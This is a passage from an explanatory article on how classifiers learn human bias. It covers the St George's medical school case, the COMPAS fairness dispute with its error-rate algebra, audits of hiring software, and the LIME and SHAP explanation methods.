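# Using explanation tools to check a classifier for human bias, and choosing a less accurate model for fairness

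## How a classifier learns human bias from past decisions

A classifier is a computer model, fitted to past examples, that sorts cases into classes such as "spam" and "not spam", or "invite" and "reject". Employers, banks, universities and public agencies use classifiers to screen people, often because applications arrive faster than staff can read them. The examples often record what officials decided in earlier years. If those officials treated women or ethnic minorities worse, a classifier that copies their decisions well will do the same. Researchers look for this bias with explanation tools, which report what a model's output depended on. An organisation that finds bias may then have to decide whether to adopt a fairer model that agrees less closely with its own records.

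### Fitting a classifier and scoring it

Each training example contains inputs that describe a case, such as exam grades, years of work or the words of an application. It also contains a recorded label, which is the answer stored for that case, such as "interviewed" or "rejected". A simple classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "invite" if the total passes a threshold. To fit it, a program starts from arbitrary weights, measures how far the outputs are from the recorded labels, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Neural networks can have millions of weights or more and combine the inputs in ways that are much harder to interpret, but engineers fit them to labels on the same principle.

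This procedure does not check whether the labels are true. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) describes a spam filter trained on a million emails, 60% of which people had labelled as spam. For each new email, the filter estimates the chance that "a human would label it as spam", which is nearly the same as the chance that it is spam. This does not hold for medical school applications, because the label "rejected" records what a selector did, not whether the applicant would have made a good doctor.

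Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's output matches the recorded label. For n cases, with yᵢ as the label of case i and ŷᵢ as the model's output for it:

accuracy = (number of cases where ŷᵢ = yᵢ) / n

A flexible model can score well on its training examples by memorising them, so engineers hold some records back for testing. With 10,000 past applications, they might train the model on 8,000 and test it on the other 2,000. If its output matches the selectors' decision in 1,800 of those, the held-out accuracy is 90%. This test can detect memorising but not prejudice, because the same selectors also decided the held-out applications. A model that has learned their prejudice will match those decisions better than one that has not.

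### Where the bias comes from

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) is the standard account of the problem. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, explains Barocas and Selbst's categories of faults with examples. The categories overlap, and one model can easily have several of the faults at once.

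The plainest way for a classifier to learn human bias is to train on prejudiced decisions as labels. Suppose that among applicants with identical grades, selectors interviewed 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Grades cannot explain the difference, but sex can. Training will therefore give "female" a negative weight, even if no programmer intends it, because that brings the classifier's outputs closer to the labels.

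Bias can also enter when nobody's past decisions were prejudiced, because an organisation has to choose something measurable to stand in for what it cares about. Databases don't record who is a "good employee", so an employer might use punctuality instead. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that if people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further from work, traffic and unreliable buses will make them late more often. A model trained to predict punctuality would then rate them lower, even if they outperform their colleagues at everything else. The bias would come from treating lateness as a measure of merit, even if the lateness records were correct.

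The sample matters as well as the labels. Fitting reduces the total error, so a group that supplies 5% of the examples has little influence on the result, and the model may never learn a pattern that holds only within that group. Overall accuracy can hide this, since a model that is right for 92% of the majority and 70% of that small group still scores about 91%. Joy Buolamwini's tests of Amazon's facial recognition software, which IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* recounts, found a far higher error rate for dark-skinned women, which a single overall figure could not have revealed. Too many records can also distort a model. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of police who pay extra attention to a neighbourhood with many immigrants and an average level of crime. They record more crime there than elsewhere, a model trained on those records rates the neighbourhood as more dangerous,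 and if the police act on the rating, they will record even more crime there.

Deleting the protected attribute (a trait such as sex or race on which law or ethics forbids unequal treatment) usually doesn't remove the bias, because other inputs, called proxies, carry the same information. A postcode can be a proxy for ethnicity, and so can a combination of details that look harmless individually. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine a company finding that 90% of the people who drive a certain model of car, live in a certain postal area and were born between 1981 and 1987 have dark skin. A fitting procedure can use such a combination without anyone at the company noticing.

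Dastin (2018) reported in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* that experimental models at Amazon penalised résumés containing the word "women's" and downgraded graduates of two all-women's colleges. The models had been trained on ten years of résumés, mostly from men. Engineers neutralised those terms but had no guarantee that the models would not find other discriminatory ways to sort people. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017 and said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

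Deleting every proxy as well would often leave very little to predict with. In the talk slides *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, Barocas (2019) uses "redundant encodings" for inputs that are relevant to the decision and also correlate with a protected attribute. He sees no obvious way to decide how much correlation should count as worrying, or how much relevance should excuse it. A degree from a women's college is evidence about both education and sex, and no statistical test can determine which of the two an employer is entitled to use.

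### St George's Hospital Medical School

The best-documented early case predates modern machine learning. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London and one of its admissions assessors, set out to automate the first reading of applications. According to IEEE Spectrum, assessors rejected about three-quarters of applicants at this stage, and roughly 70% of those interviewed received an offer. Franglen wanted to save time and hoped to remove inconsistencies between assessors.

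Franglen studied how the staff made their selections, then adjusted the program until it chose the same way. *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), reports that by 1979 the program had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. IEEE Spectrum gives the same figure as the share of the time that program and panel agreed, which is a different quantity, but the match was close on either reading. By 1982 the program did all of the initial selection.

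Some of what the program had copied was discrimination. The national application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth, a proxy that someone had added deliberately. IEEE Spectrum reports that applicants lost 15 points for a non-European name and an average of three for being a woman. Zuiderveen Borgesius's 2018 study says the program was trained on old admission files, but the later article with Gerards, which quotes the official inquiry, says Franglen observed the selectors over several years and entered the negative weights by hand so that the program's output would resemble their decisions. The difference matters less than it might seem, because a fitting procedure does automatically what Franglen did manually. Both adjust the weights until the output matches past decisions, and these past decisions penalized women and applicants with non-European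 names.

William Evans, a junior administrator at the school, reported the discrimination in 1984, and a manager told Evans to keep it confidential. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer there at the time, recounts this in *a racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020). In November 1986, Collier saw Evans using the program and asked Evans to enter one half-processed applicant as male and Caucasian. The applicant scored 19. Entered as female and non-Caucasian, the same applicant scored 37. A score of 19 meant an interview and 37 meant a rejection, so higher was worse. IEEE Spectrum describes points being taken off, so the two accounts disagree about the direction of the scale, but the 18-point gap equals the sum of the two penalties.

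Collier and a colleague, the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated race discrimination in Britain at the time. The Commission published its findings on 25 February 1988. Four days later, a minister told Parliament in a written answer that the school accepted the bias as proven (Hansard, *St George's medical school*, 1988). As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or race. Three rejected applicants later received offers.

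Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program introduced no new bias and was "merely reflecting that already in the system". They were right about where the bias came from, which is also why agreement with the panel was a poor test of the program. Sixty in 2,000 is 3%, so a version without the penalties would probably have agreed with the panel only slightly less often, and anyone choosing between the two by agreement alone would have kept the penalties. "Merely" also understates the change. Panel members differ and may change their minds, while the program applied the same penalty to every file, year after year, and the Commission found that many staff regarded the machine as beyond question.

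### What explanation tools report

In that office, Collier asked for a paired test, which compares two versions of a case that differ only in a protected attribute or in a cue to it. The test was easy to run and easy to follow up, because somebody had written the penalties down. IEEE Spectrum argues that although discrimination was common across British universities, St George's was caught because its program contained the bias in a form that investigators could verify. A modern fitted model seldom has a line that reads "female, minus three". Its treatment of women may be spread over thousands of weights, none of which means anything by itself. Explanation tools try to recover from the outside the kind of information that Collier could read on a screen.

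Explanation tools produce several kinds of output. A feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the model's output, such as minus 15 for a surname and plus 8 for a chemistry grade. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to a case that would reverse the decision, such as a better grade or, if the classifier is biased, a different birthplace. A heatmap colours an image to show which regions affected the output most. A concept score measures how strongly the output responds to something people have a word for, such as "smiling" or "grey hair", rather than to single pixels. A language model can also generate an explanation in ordinary sentences, although these may not describe what produced its answer. The same concern applies to every form of explanation to some degree, and researchers use the word fidelity for how closely an explanation matches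 what the model does.

### Unequal treatment and unequal outcomes

Collier's test showed unequal treatment, because the rule produced a different decision for the same applicant when the sex and race fields changed. Outcomes are unequal when one group receives the good decision at a lower rate than another, whatever rule produced the decisions. British law makes a roughly similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination, as American law does between disparate treatment and disparate impact. In both countries, an unequal outcome can be lawful if the organisation has a good enough justification for the rule behind it.

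Biased selection and unequal outcomes can each occur without obvious signs of the other. St George's would have seemed fair to anyone who checked only the make-up of its student body. By Lowry and Macpherson's figures, 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School. Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, explains how the school could discriminate at the first screen and still admit many minority students. Of its non-Caucasian entrants, 37% came in through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill leftover places once exam results are out, compared with 11% of its Caucasian entrants. These non-Caucasian students had earned the grades but got their places only in the late round.

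Graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973 show the opposite. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) gives the overall rates as about 44.3% for men and 34.6% for women, although each department admitted men and women at approximately the same rate. Women had applied more often to the most selective departments. In an invented example, one department admits 60% of both men and women, and another admits 20% of both. If 80 of 100 men apply to the easier department and 20 to the harder one, 52 get in (48 plus 4). If 20 of 100 women apply to the easier department and 80 to the harder one, 28 get in (12 plus 16), though neither department favours men or women. Equal rates within departments don't prove that every application was treated equally, and the paper does not claim that the overall result was fair. Socialisation and schooling had steered women towards crowded and poorly funded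 fields, which is open to objection even if no admissions committee was biased.

Classifiers make the legal distinction between treatment and impact harder to maintain. Reviewing Barocas and Selbst's article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, one reviewer thought the St George's program should alarm anyone already uneasy about that distinction. The selectors treated people unequally, and the program reproduced their choices without any motive. A model that never receives sex as an input but penalises the word "women's" is just as hard to place in either category, because it passes a paired test that changes only the sex field and fails one that changes the word.

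A model that ignores race can produce less equal outcomes than one that uses it. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) compares models that predict which college applicants will end up with low grades, meaning an average below 2.75 on the American four-point scale. To keep academic standards constant, the comparison fixes the share of such students among those admitted at 14%. With a model that ignores race, 7% of the admitted students are Black. Adjusting the data first, so that Black and white students have the same average on every high school measure, raises the figure to 11%, and using race as an input raises it to 19%. The model that ignored race placed some students in the second-highest tenth for risk of low grades, while the model that used race correctly placed them in the lowest tenth. The paper leaves open whether American law would allow a college to use the model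 that includes race.

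## Measures of group fairness and the dispute over which to use

When a classifier's decisions fall unevenly on two groups, someone has to decide which statistics should be equal across the groups. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) lists eleven proposals. Eight need only a small table of counts. The best-known dispute in the field began when two parties used different rates calculated from the same table.

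### Four counts and the rates they give

Comparing a classifier's prediction with a person's recorded label gives one of four results. A true positive is a person the model flags whose label is positive, and a false positive is a person it flags whose label is negative. A false negative is a person it does not flag whose label is positive, and a true negative is a person it does not flag whose label is negative. "Positive" means only that the person has the trait or outcome the model is meant to detect, which can be something bad, such as a new arrest.

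The counts below come from *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the methods paper behind a 2016 investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. The label is positive if police arrested the defendant for a new offence within two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
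| Flagged, new arrest (true positives, TP) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest (false positives, FP) | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest (false negatives, FN) | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest (true negatives, TN) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

Dividing these counts by one another gives the rates that people argue about.

| Rate | Calculation | Black defendants | White defendants |
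|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / total | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / total | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 72.0% | 52.3% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 37.0% | 40.9% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / total | 63.8% | 67.0% |

Demographic parity requires the same share of each group to be flagged. Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. Equal opportunity is a weaker condition that requires only equal true positive rates. Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025) define all three in *Explanations as Bias Detectors*. COMPAS fails all three by a wide margin. Its false discovery rates are much closer together and differ in the other direction.

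The false positive rate and the false discovery rate have the same numerator, and people often confuse them. Dividing the 805 false positives by all 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest gives the false positive rate. Dividing the same 805 by the 2,174 Black defendants whom COMPAS flagged gives the false discovery rate. Even the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate in words that describe the false discovery rate.

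Demographic parity is the only one of these conditions that ignores the recorded labels. If base rates really differ between groups, a model that predicted everyone's behaviour perfectly would violate it, and Hedden reports that most writers reject it for that reason. But the other conditions treat the labels as correct, so a model can meet them by reproducing biased labels. A program that matched every decision of the St George's selectors would have had no false positives or false negatives in any group, so it would have met equalized odds while repeating every discriminatory rejection.

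Many tools output a score, and officials or engineers then choose a threshold above which the score counts as a flag. Calibration is a condition on the scores. For example, about 70% of people with a score of 0.7 should turn out positive in each group. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a looser version in which each score must correspond to the same risk in both groups, but that risk need not equal the score. This version suits COMPAS, whose scores run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities.

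Calibration does not guarantee equal false discovery rates. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, everyone flagged in one group has a score of 0.6, and the people flagged in another group are split evenly between 0.6 and 0.9. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, 60% of the flags in the first group will be correct, compared with 75% in the second. The share of flags that are correct is the positive predictive value (PPV), which equals one minus the false discovery rate. Chouldechova calls equal PPV across groups predictive parity.

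### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS scores come from a questionnaire that covers topics such as prior arrests, employment, housing and drug use, but not race. ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, and matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth. The error tables cover the 7,214 people with two years of follow-up. ProPublica counted medium and high scores (5 or more) as flags because, according to the user guide from Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, they attract more interest from supervision agencies than low scores.

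ProPublica's main finding was a gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants. Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white ones. Among people with a new arrest, it had given a low score to 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white ones. ProPublica also used a statistical model to adjust for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending, and reported that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a medium or high score.

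Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion of racial bias. The company relied on predictive parity, meaning that flagged Black and white defendants were about equally likely to reoffend. ProPublica's table supports this, with a PPV of 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white ones. Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had neglected the difference in base rates and inflated the false positive rate by counting medium scores as flags.

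ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* deals well with the complaint about medium scores. When ProPublica counted only high scores as flags, the gap grew: among defendants with no new offence, Black defendants were three times as likely as white ones to be flagged. Its use of likelihood ratios is weaker. A likelihood ratio is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, and it measures how much a flag multiplies the odds of reoffending. The ratio is 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white ones. ProPublica concluded that white defendants with higher scores were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with higher scores, but its own figures show that 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended, compared with 63% of flagged Black defendants. A flag multiplies the odds by more for white defendants, but their odds start lower.

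The exact percentages deserve some caution. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reported an important problem in how ProPublica assembled the two-year samples, which many later fairness studies have reused. The conflict between the two measures is algebraic, so it does not depend on the exact figures.

### Why both sides could be right

Take a group of N people in which a share p has a positive label. The model catches TPR × p × N of them, and these are its true positives. Since PPV is the correct share of all flags, the total number of flags is the number of true positives divided by PPV. Subtracting the true positives leaves the false positives:

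FP = TPR × p × N × (1 − PPV) / PPV

The group has (1 − p) × N people with negative labels. Dividing by that number gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose two groups have the same PPV and the same true positive rate, both 0.7, but base rates of 50% and 20%. In the first group, 500 of every 1,000 people are positive. The model flags 500 people, 350 of them correctly. The other 150 are false positives among 500 negatives, a false positive rate of 30%. In the second group, 200 of every 1,000 people are positive. The model flags 200 people, 140 of them correctly. The other 60 are false positives among 800 negatives, a rate of 7.5%. A person with a negative label is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group, even though flags are equally reliable in both groups and the model finds the same share of positives in each.

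Moving a threshold does not remove the conflict. An engineer could lower the second group's threshold until its false positive rate also reached 30%, producing 240 false positives. Even if the model then flagged all 200 positives, only 200 of its 440 flags, or 45%, would be correct, compared with 70% in the first group.

Chouldechova derived this formula and concluded that if two groups have different base rates but equal PPV, their false positive rates and false negative rates cannot both be equal. The exception is a model that makes no false positives, since its PPV is 1 and its false positive rate is zero whatever the base rate. The COMPAS figures are consistent with this. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and true positive rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, the lower base rate among white defendants would alone have reduced their false positive rate to about 27%. The actual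 rate is even lower because COMPAS also correctly flagged a smaller share of the white defendants who reoffended.

Chouldechova also calculated how unequal false positive rates affect sentences under a simple rule that gives flagged defendants a long penalty and everyone else a short one. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between the groups equals the difference between the long and short penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the long penalty were a year longer than the short one, then by ProPublica's figures, Black defendants who did not reoffend would get about 11 weeks more on average than white defendants who did not reoffend.

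Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that does not require a threshold. Their three conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that people with positive labels have the same average score in each group, and that people with negative labels do too. All three can hold together only when prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

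A short calculation shows why. If scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to its number of positives, because ten people with a score of 0.7 contribute seven points and, on average, seven positives. Call the average score of the positives a and that of the negatives b. Then p × a + (1 − p) × b = p, which rearranges to

b = p/(1 − p) × (1 − a)

If the positives' average score, a, is 0.7, the negatives' average score, b, is 0.3 when the base rate is 50% and 0.075 when it is 20%. Both averages can be the same at two different base rates only if a = 1 and b = 0, which is perfect prediction.

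If base rates are equal, some set of scores is guaranteed to meet all three conditions, but it may be the useless set in which everybody gets the same score. Relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't help much either. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that scores can come close to meeting all three only if prediction is close to perfect or base rates are close to equal. The theorem covers any method of assigning scores, including a panel of human judges.

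The base rates in the Broward County data may be wrong, because the labels record arrests. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that police often arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offence, especially for low-level crimes such as minor drug use. Part of the gap between 51% and 39% may therefore come from policing. If so, a score can be calibrated to arrests and still overstate how often Black defendants commit crimes.

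### Reliable scores or equal errors

Corbett-Davies and Goel would accept unequal error rates. They want decision-makers to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply one threshold to everyone. A group's false positive rate depends on the distribution of risk within the group as well as on the model. If one group has many people just above the threshold, it will have many false positives even when every estimate is right. To equalize the rates, a court would have to detain some lower-risk members of one group or release some higher-risk members of another, which would usually also reduce accuracy.

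Their example about sex is persuasive. Women typically reoffend less than men with similar criminal histories, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. ProPublica found this in Broward County, where 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, against 61.2% of men. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but the county did not use it. Some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, have adopted sex-specific tools, which score men and women differently so that a given score indicates the same risk for both.

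Corbett-Davies and Goel do not consider calibration sufficient for fairness, because it is easy to discriminate with calibrated scores. For example, a bank could give every applicant from a neighbourhood the neighbourhood's average default rate, say 20%, and ignore income and credit history. If Black and white residents there default equally often, the scores are calibrated. The bank could then refuse everyone from a neighbourhood where most applicants are Black, including a Black applicant whose real risk is 5%. This is close to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole districts. A calibration test would not detect it, but anyone who checked which inputs the bank had left out would easily see it.

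Hedden goes further and argues that calibration within groups is the only one of the eleven criteria that fairness could require. In the supporting example, people in two rooms each hold a coin with a known bias, and an algorithm has to predict whose coin will land heads. The best possible algorithm uses each coin's bias as the score, and it is hard to see how that could wrong anyone for sitting in a particular room.

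In a version with round numbers, room A has ten coins that land heads 90% of the time and ten that do so 10% of the time. Room B has ten coins at 60% and ten at 40%. The expected number of heads is ten in each room, so the base rates are equal. The algorithm predicts heads for every coin above 50%. On average, room A has one false positive among ten tails, a rate of 10%, and room B has four, a rate of 40%. Yet the algorithm is plainly fair, and no better one exists. If that is right, unequal error rates cannot be unfair in themselves.

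*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply in which Hertweck and three colleagues argue that different types of prediction call for different fairness constraints. Unlike a coin's bias, which is a property of that coin, a defendant's risk score is based on what other people with similar answers did, and those people's records may reflect poverty or heavy policing. Hu raises a further problem, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Unless a score is perfectly accurate, calibrating it for Black and white defendants will leave it uncalibrated for some other groups those people belong to, so it does not "mean the same thing" for every group. Hedden's example does seem to establish the narrow point that a gap in error rates does not prove unfairness, but it gives much less reason to ignore such a gap in a real court, where nobody can read a defendant's true risk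 off a label.

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguishes the measures by their purpose. Predictive parity is about how far a judge should believe a score. Hellman thinks this is the wrong kind of measure for fairness, which usually concerns what people do to one another. Error rates are relevant to action because whoever sets a threshold decides how many people to detain needlessly in order to avoid releasing one who reoffends. A court ought to weigh those two mistakes the same way for Black and white defendants.

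Hellman compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups. For COMPAS it is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, as if needless detention were the more acceptable error for one group and needless release for the other. But the ratio also depends on a group's base rate, so Hellman treats a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness itself. Hedden allows that violations of criteria other than calibration may also be evidence of bias. They disagree less than the labels "calibration" and "error rates" suggest, and on either view it makes sense to investigate a gap like the one in COMPAS.

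Hellman would prefer to make the tool more accurate, even if that requires using race. For example, unstable housing might predict reoffending for white defendants but not for Black defendants, and a model that used race could count it only for white defendants. Better prediction reduces both false positives and false negatives. Corbett-Davies and Goel would also let a model use protected attributes where that improves its estimates.

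The right measure may also depend on what happens to the people a model flags. A false positive that leads to jail seriously harms someone, but if the flag only leads to an offer of support services, the person may gain from the mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Mayson and Grant for this point, and Long for the further claim that thresholds should differ when a mistake harms one group more than another. Amsterdam had to make such a judgement when it built a model to select welfare applications for checks.

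### Judging the process

Some critics think it is a mistake to argue over which rates to equalize. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that the impossibility results reflect a narrow, formal way of thinking about fairness, and proposes a "substantive" approach instead. In an earlier paper, Green and Hu objected that calling a conflict between statistics an impossibility of fairness was "mistaking the map for the territory". The mathematical results still hold, because reforming the courts would not change the formula for the false positive rate. But reform can change the numbers that go into the formula by reducing the gap in base rates, and it can make a flag less harmful.

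Others look at how a model reaches its decisions. Papanikou and colleagues distinguish distributive fairness, which concerns outcomes, from procedural fairness, which concerns the inputs a model uses. An input may be objectionable because people did not choose it, because the records of it are unreliable, because it invades privacy or because it has no causal connection with what the model predicts. A defendant can object on these grounds without comparing error rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists similar objections, including that a decision is arbitrary or that nobody can explain it.

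The St George's program would have failed a process test because it penalized women and non-European names, even though its outputs agreed with the labels. Explanation tools are attractive for the same reason, since they show which inputs affected a decision. But acceptable inputs do not guarantee acceptable outcomes. A large 2026 study of hiring software found wide racial gaps in a system whose inputs were applicants' moves in computer games.

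### The four-fifths rule and four million job applications

American employment practice has its own measure, a relaxed form of demographic parity. An investigator divides the selection rate of one group by that of the group with the highest rate. If this impact ratio is below 0.8, the difference counts as large enough to matter, which is why people call it the four-fifths rule. Guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, also asks whether the difference could easily be chance. For selection rates s₁ and s₂ among n₁ and n₂ applicants, with p̂ as the rate for both groups together, the test is

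z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

and a value of at least 1.96 counts as significant. An employer who interviews 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women has an impact ratio of 0.7 but a z of only 0.96. With 1,000 of 2,000 men and 700 of 2,000 women the ratio is the same and z is 9.6.

*Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, an article in a Georgetown law journal, warns that the rule is a crude screen for discrimination, not a legal test of it. The rule will flag some harmless practices and miss some harmful ones. Its result also depends on which decisions the investigator groups together before calculating the ratio.

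*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows how much that choice matters. The researchers obtained records from pymetrics, a company that sells screening software to employers. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of processing. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish how at least 50 current employees in the role played from how random people in its database played. Applicants who scored above 0.5 received a "recommend". The researchers treat any lower score as a likely rejection because positions received an average of 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read them all.

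Across all positions combined, the software recommended 58.3% of white, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold, and pymetrics staff had reached the same conclusion in earlier research. Bommasani and colleagues then ran the test on each position separately, as federal guidelines direct ordinary employers to do. They left out comparisons with too few applicants who had stated their race, and they corrected for the number of tests because a few positions among hundreds will fail by chance.

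| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions that failed the test | 10.62% | 5.32% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Further applications recommended at the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Without the correction for multiple tests, 17.6% of positions failed for Black applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, explains how pooling can conceal such gaps. Suppose a tool recommends 80% of Black and 60% of white applicants for warehouse jobs, and 30% of Black and 60% of white applicants for finance jobs. If each group applies in equal numbers to both kinds of job, the pooled rates are 55% and 60%, an impact ratio of 0.92. For the finance jobs alone, the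 ratio is 0.5. The Berkeley admissions data showed the reverse pattern, with a gap in the pooled figures that was absent within departments. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, and its official example appears to merge data from different employers, so pymetrics could have passed an audit that followed it.

These gaps appeared even though the games contained no names, colleges or other obvious proxies, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. The researchers could not establish that any employer broke the law, because they had no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, could not see whether a less discriminatory alternative was available, and did not know whom the employers eventually hired. Only about 40% of applicants had stated their race, and the researchers expect that the missing answers led them to undercount the affected positions and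 applicants. It is not known whether results from game-based assessments also apply to software that reads résumés.

Bommasani and colleagues also found a harm that comparing group rates would not reveal. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. This is probably because pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for any application within 330 days, so a person who scored poorly with one model tended to do badly with the others. When the researchers ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of the models, at least 52 recommended each applicant. But applicants would have had to apply to 25 positions to bring their chance of being rejected from all of them below one in a thousand, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

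## Auditing with a score for each input: LIME and SHAP

An auditor who finds a gap between groups will usually want to know which inputs produced it. The most common tool for this is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its effect on the output. LIME and SHAP, the two best-known methods, compute these numbers for one person at a time. Both work by sending cases to the model and reading its outputs, so an auditor can use them on a model whose weights are secret or too numerous to interpret.

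### LIME

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) designed it in *Why Should I Trust You?* on the assumption that a complicated model may behave simply for cases similar to one person's, much as a short stretch of a curve looks almost straight. LIME has four steps.

1. Vary the case. For a text, LIME makes thousands of versions in which a random selection of the words is missing. For a table of inputs, such as age and occupation, it makes versions with different values.
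2. Query the model. LIME sends each version z to the model and records the output f(z).
3. Weight by closeness. A version that differs little from the original case x counts for more. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is the distance between the two and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows.
4. Fit a simple model. LIME looks for a linear model g whose outputs match the recorded ones as closely as possible, by minimising the weighted squared error:

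Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The weights of g are the explanation. A linear model with hundreds of inputs would be no easier to read than the original model, so Ribeiro and colleagues add a penalty for complexity. In practice, they limit g to a fixed number of inputs, choose them using a form of regression that sets weak weights to zero, and then refit g using only those inputs.

Suppose a hiring model gives a score of 0.40 to a résumé containing the words "women's" and "captain". The score is 0.60 without "women's", 0.35 without "captain", and 0.55 without either. A linear model that starts at 0.55, subtracts 0.20 if "women's" is present and adds 0.05 if "captain" is present reproduces all four scores. LIME would report −0.20 for "women's" and +0.05 for "captain". Real models rarely fit a straight line this well, and the closeness weights then determine which errors count most in the fit.

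Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts, but the explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Held-out accuracy could not reveal this problem because the test posts came from the same collection.

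If a model's behaviour is very irregular even close to the case, no linear model will describe it faithfully. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well g fits the sampled versions and showing users the result. LIME's weights also depend on its settings. In *On Detecting Biased Predictions with Post-hoc Explanation Methods*, Ruggeri, Dethise and Canini (2023) applied LIME to neural networks that predicted income from the Adult data, a set of 1994 US census records that fairness researchers often use. LIME's weights for weekly working hours followed a clear trend when the hours were grouped into four ranges, and the opposite trend when they were not. An auditor who tried only one setting could easily mistake the trend for a fact about the model.

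### SHAP

The effect of an input often depends on which other inputs the model already has. Suppose a hiring model's average score is 0.50. The average is 0.70 among people with a certain applicant's grades and 0.40 among people of the applicant's sex, and with both facts known the score is 0.50. If grades come first, they add 0.20 and sex then subtracts 0.20. If sex comes first, it subtracts 0.10 and grades then add 0.10. Neither order is preferable, so SHAP averages the two, which gives +0.15 for grades and −0.15 for sex. These effects cancel, so this applicant's score equals the overall average.

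Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took this rule from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley had proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a team among its players. With n inputs, the score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

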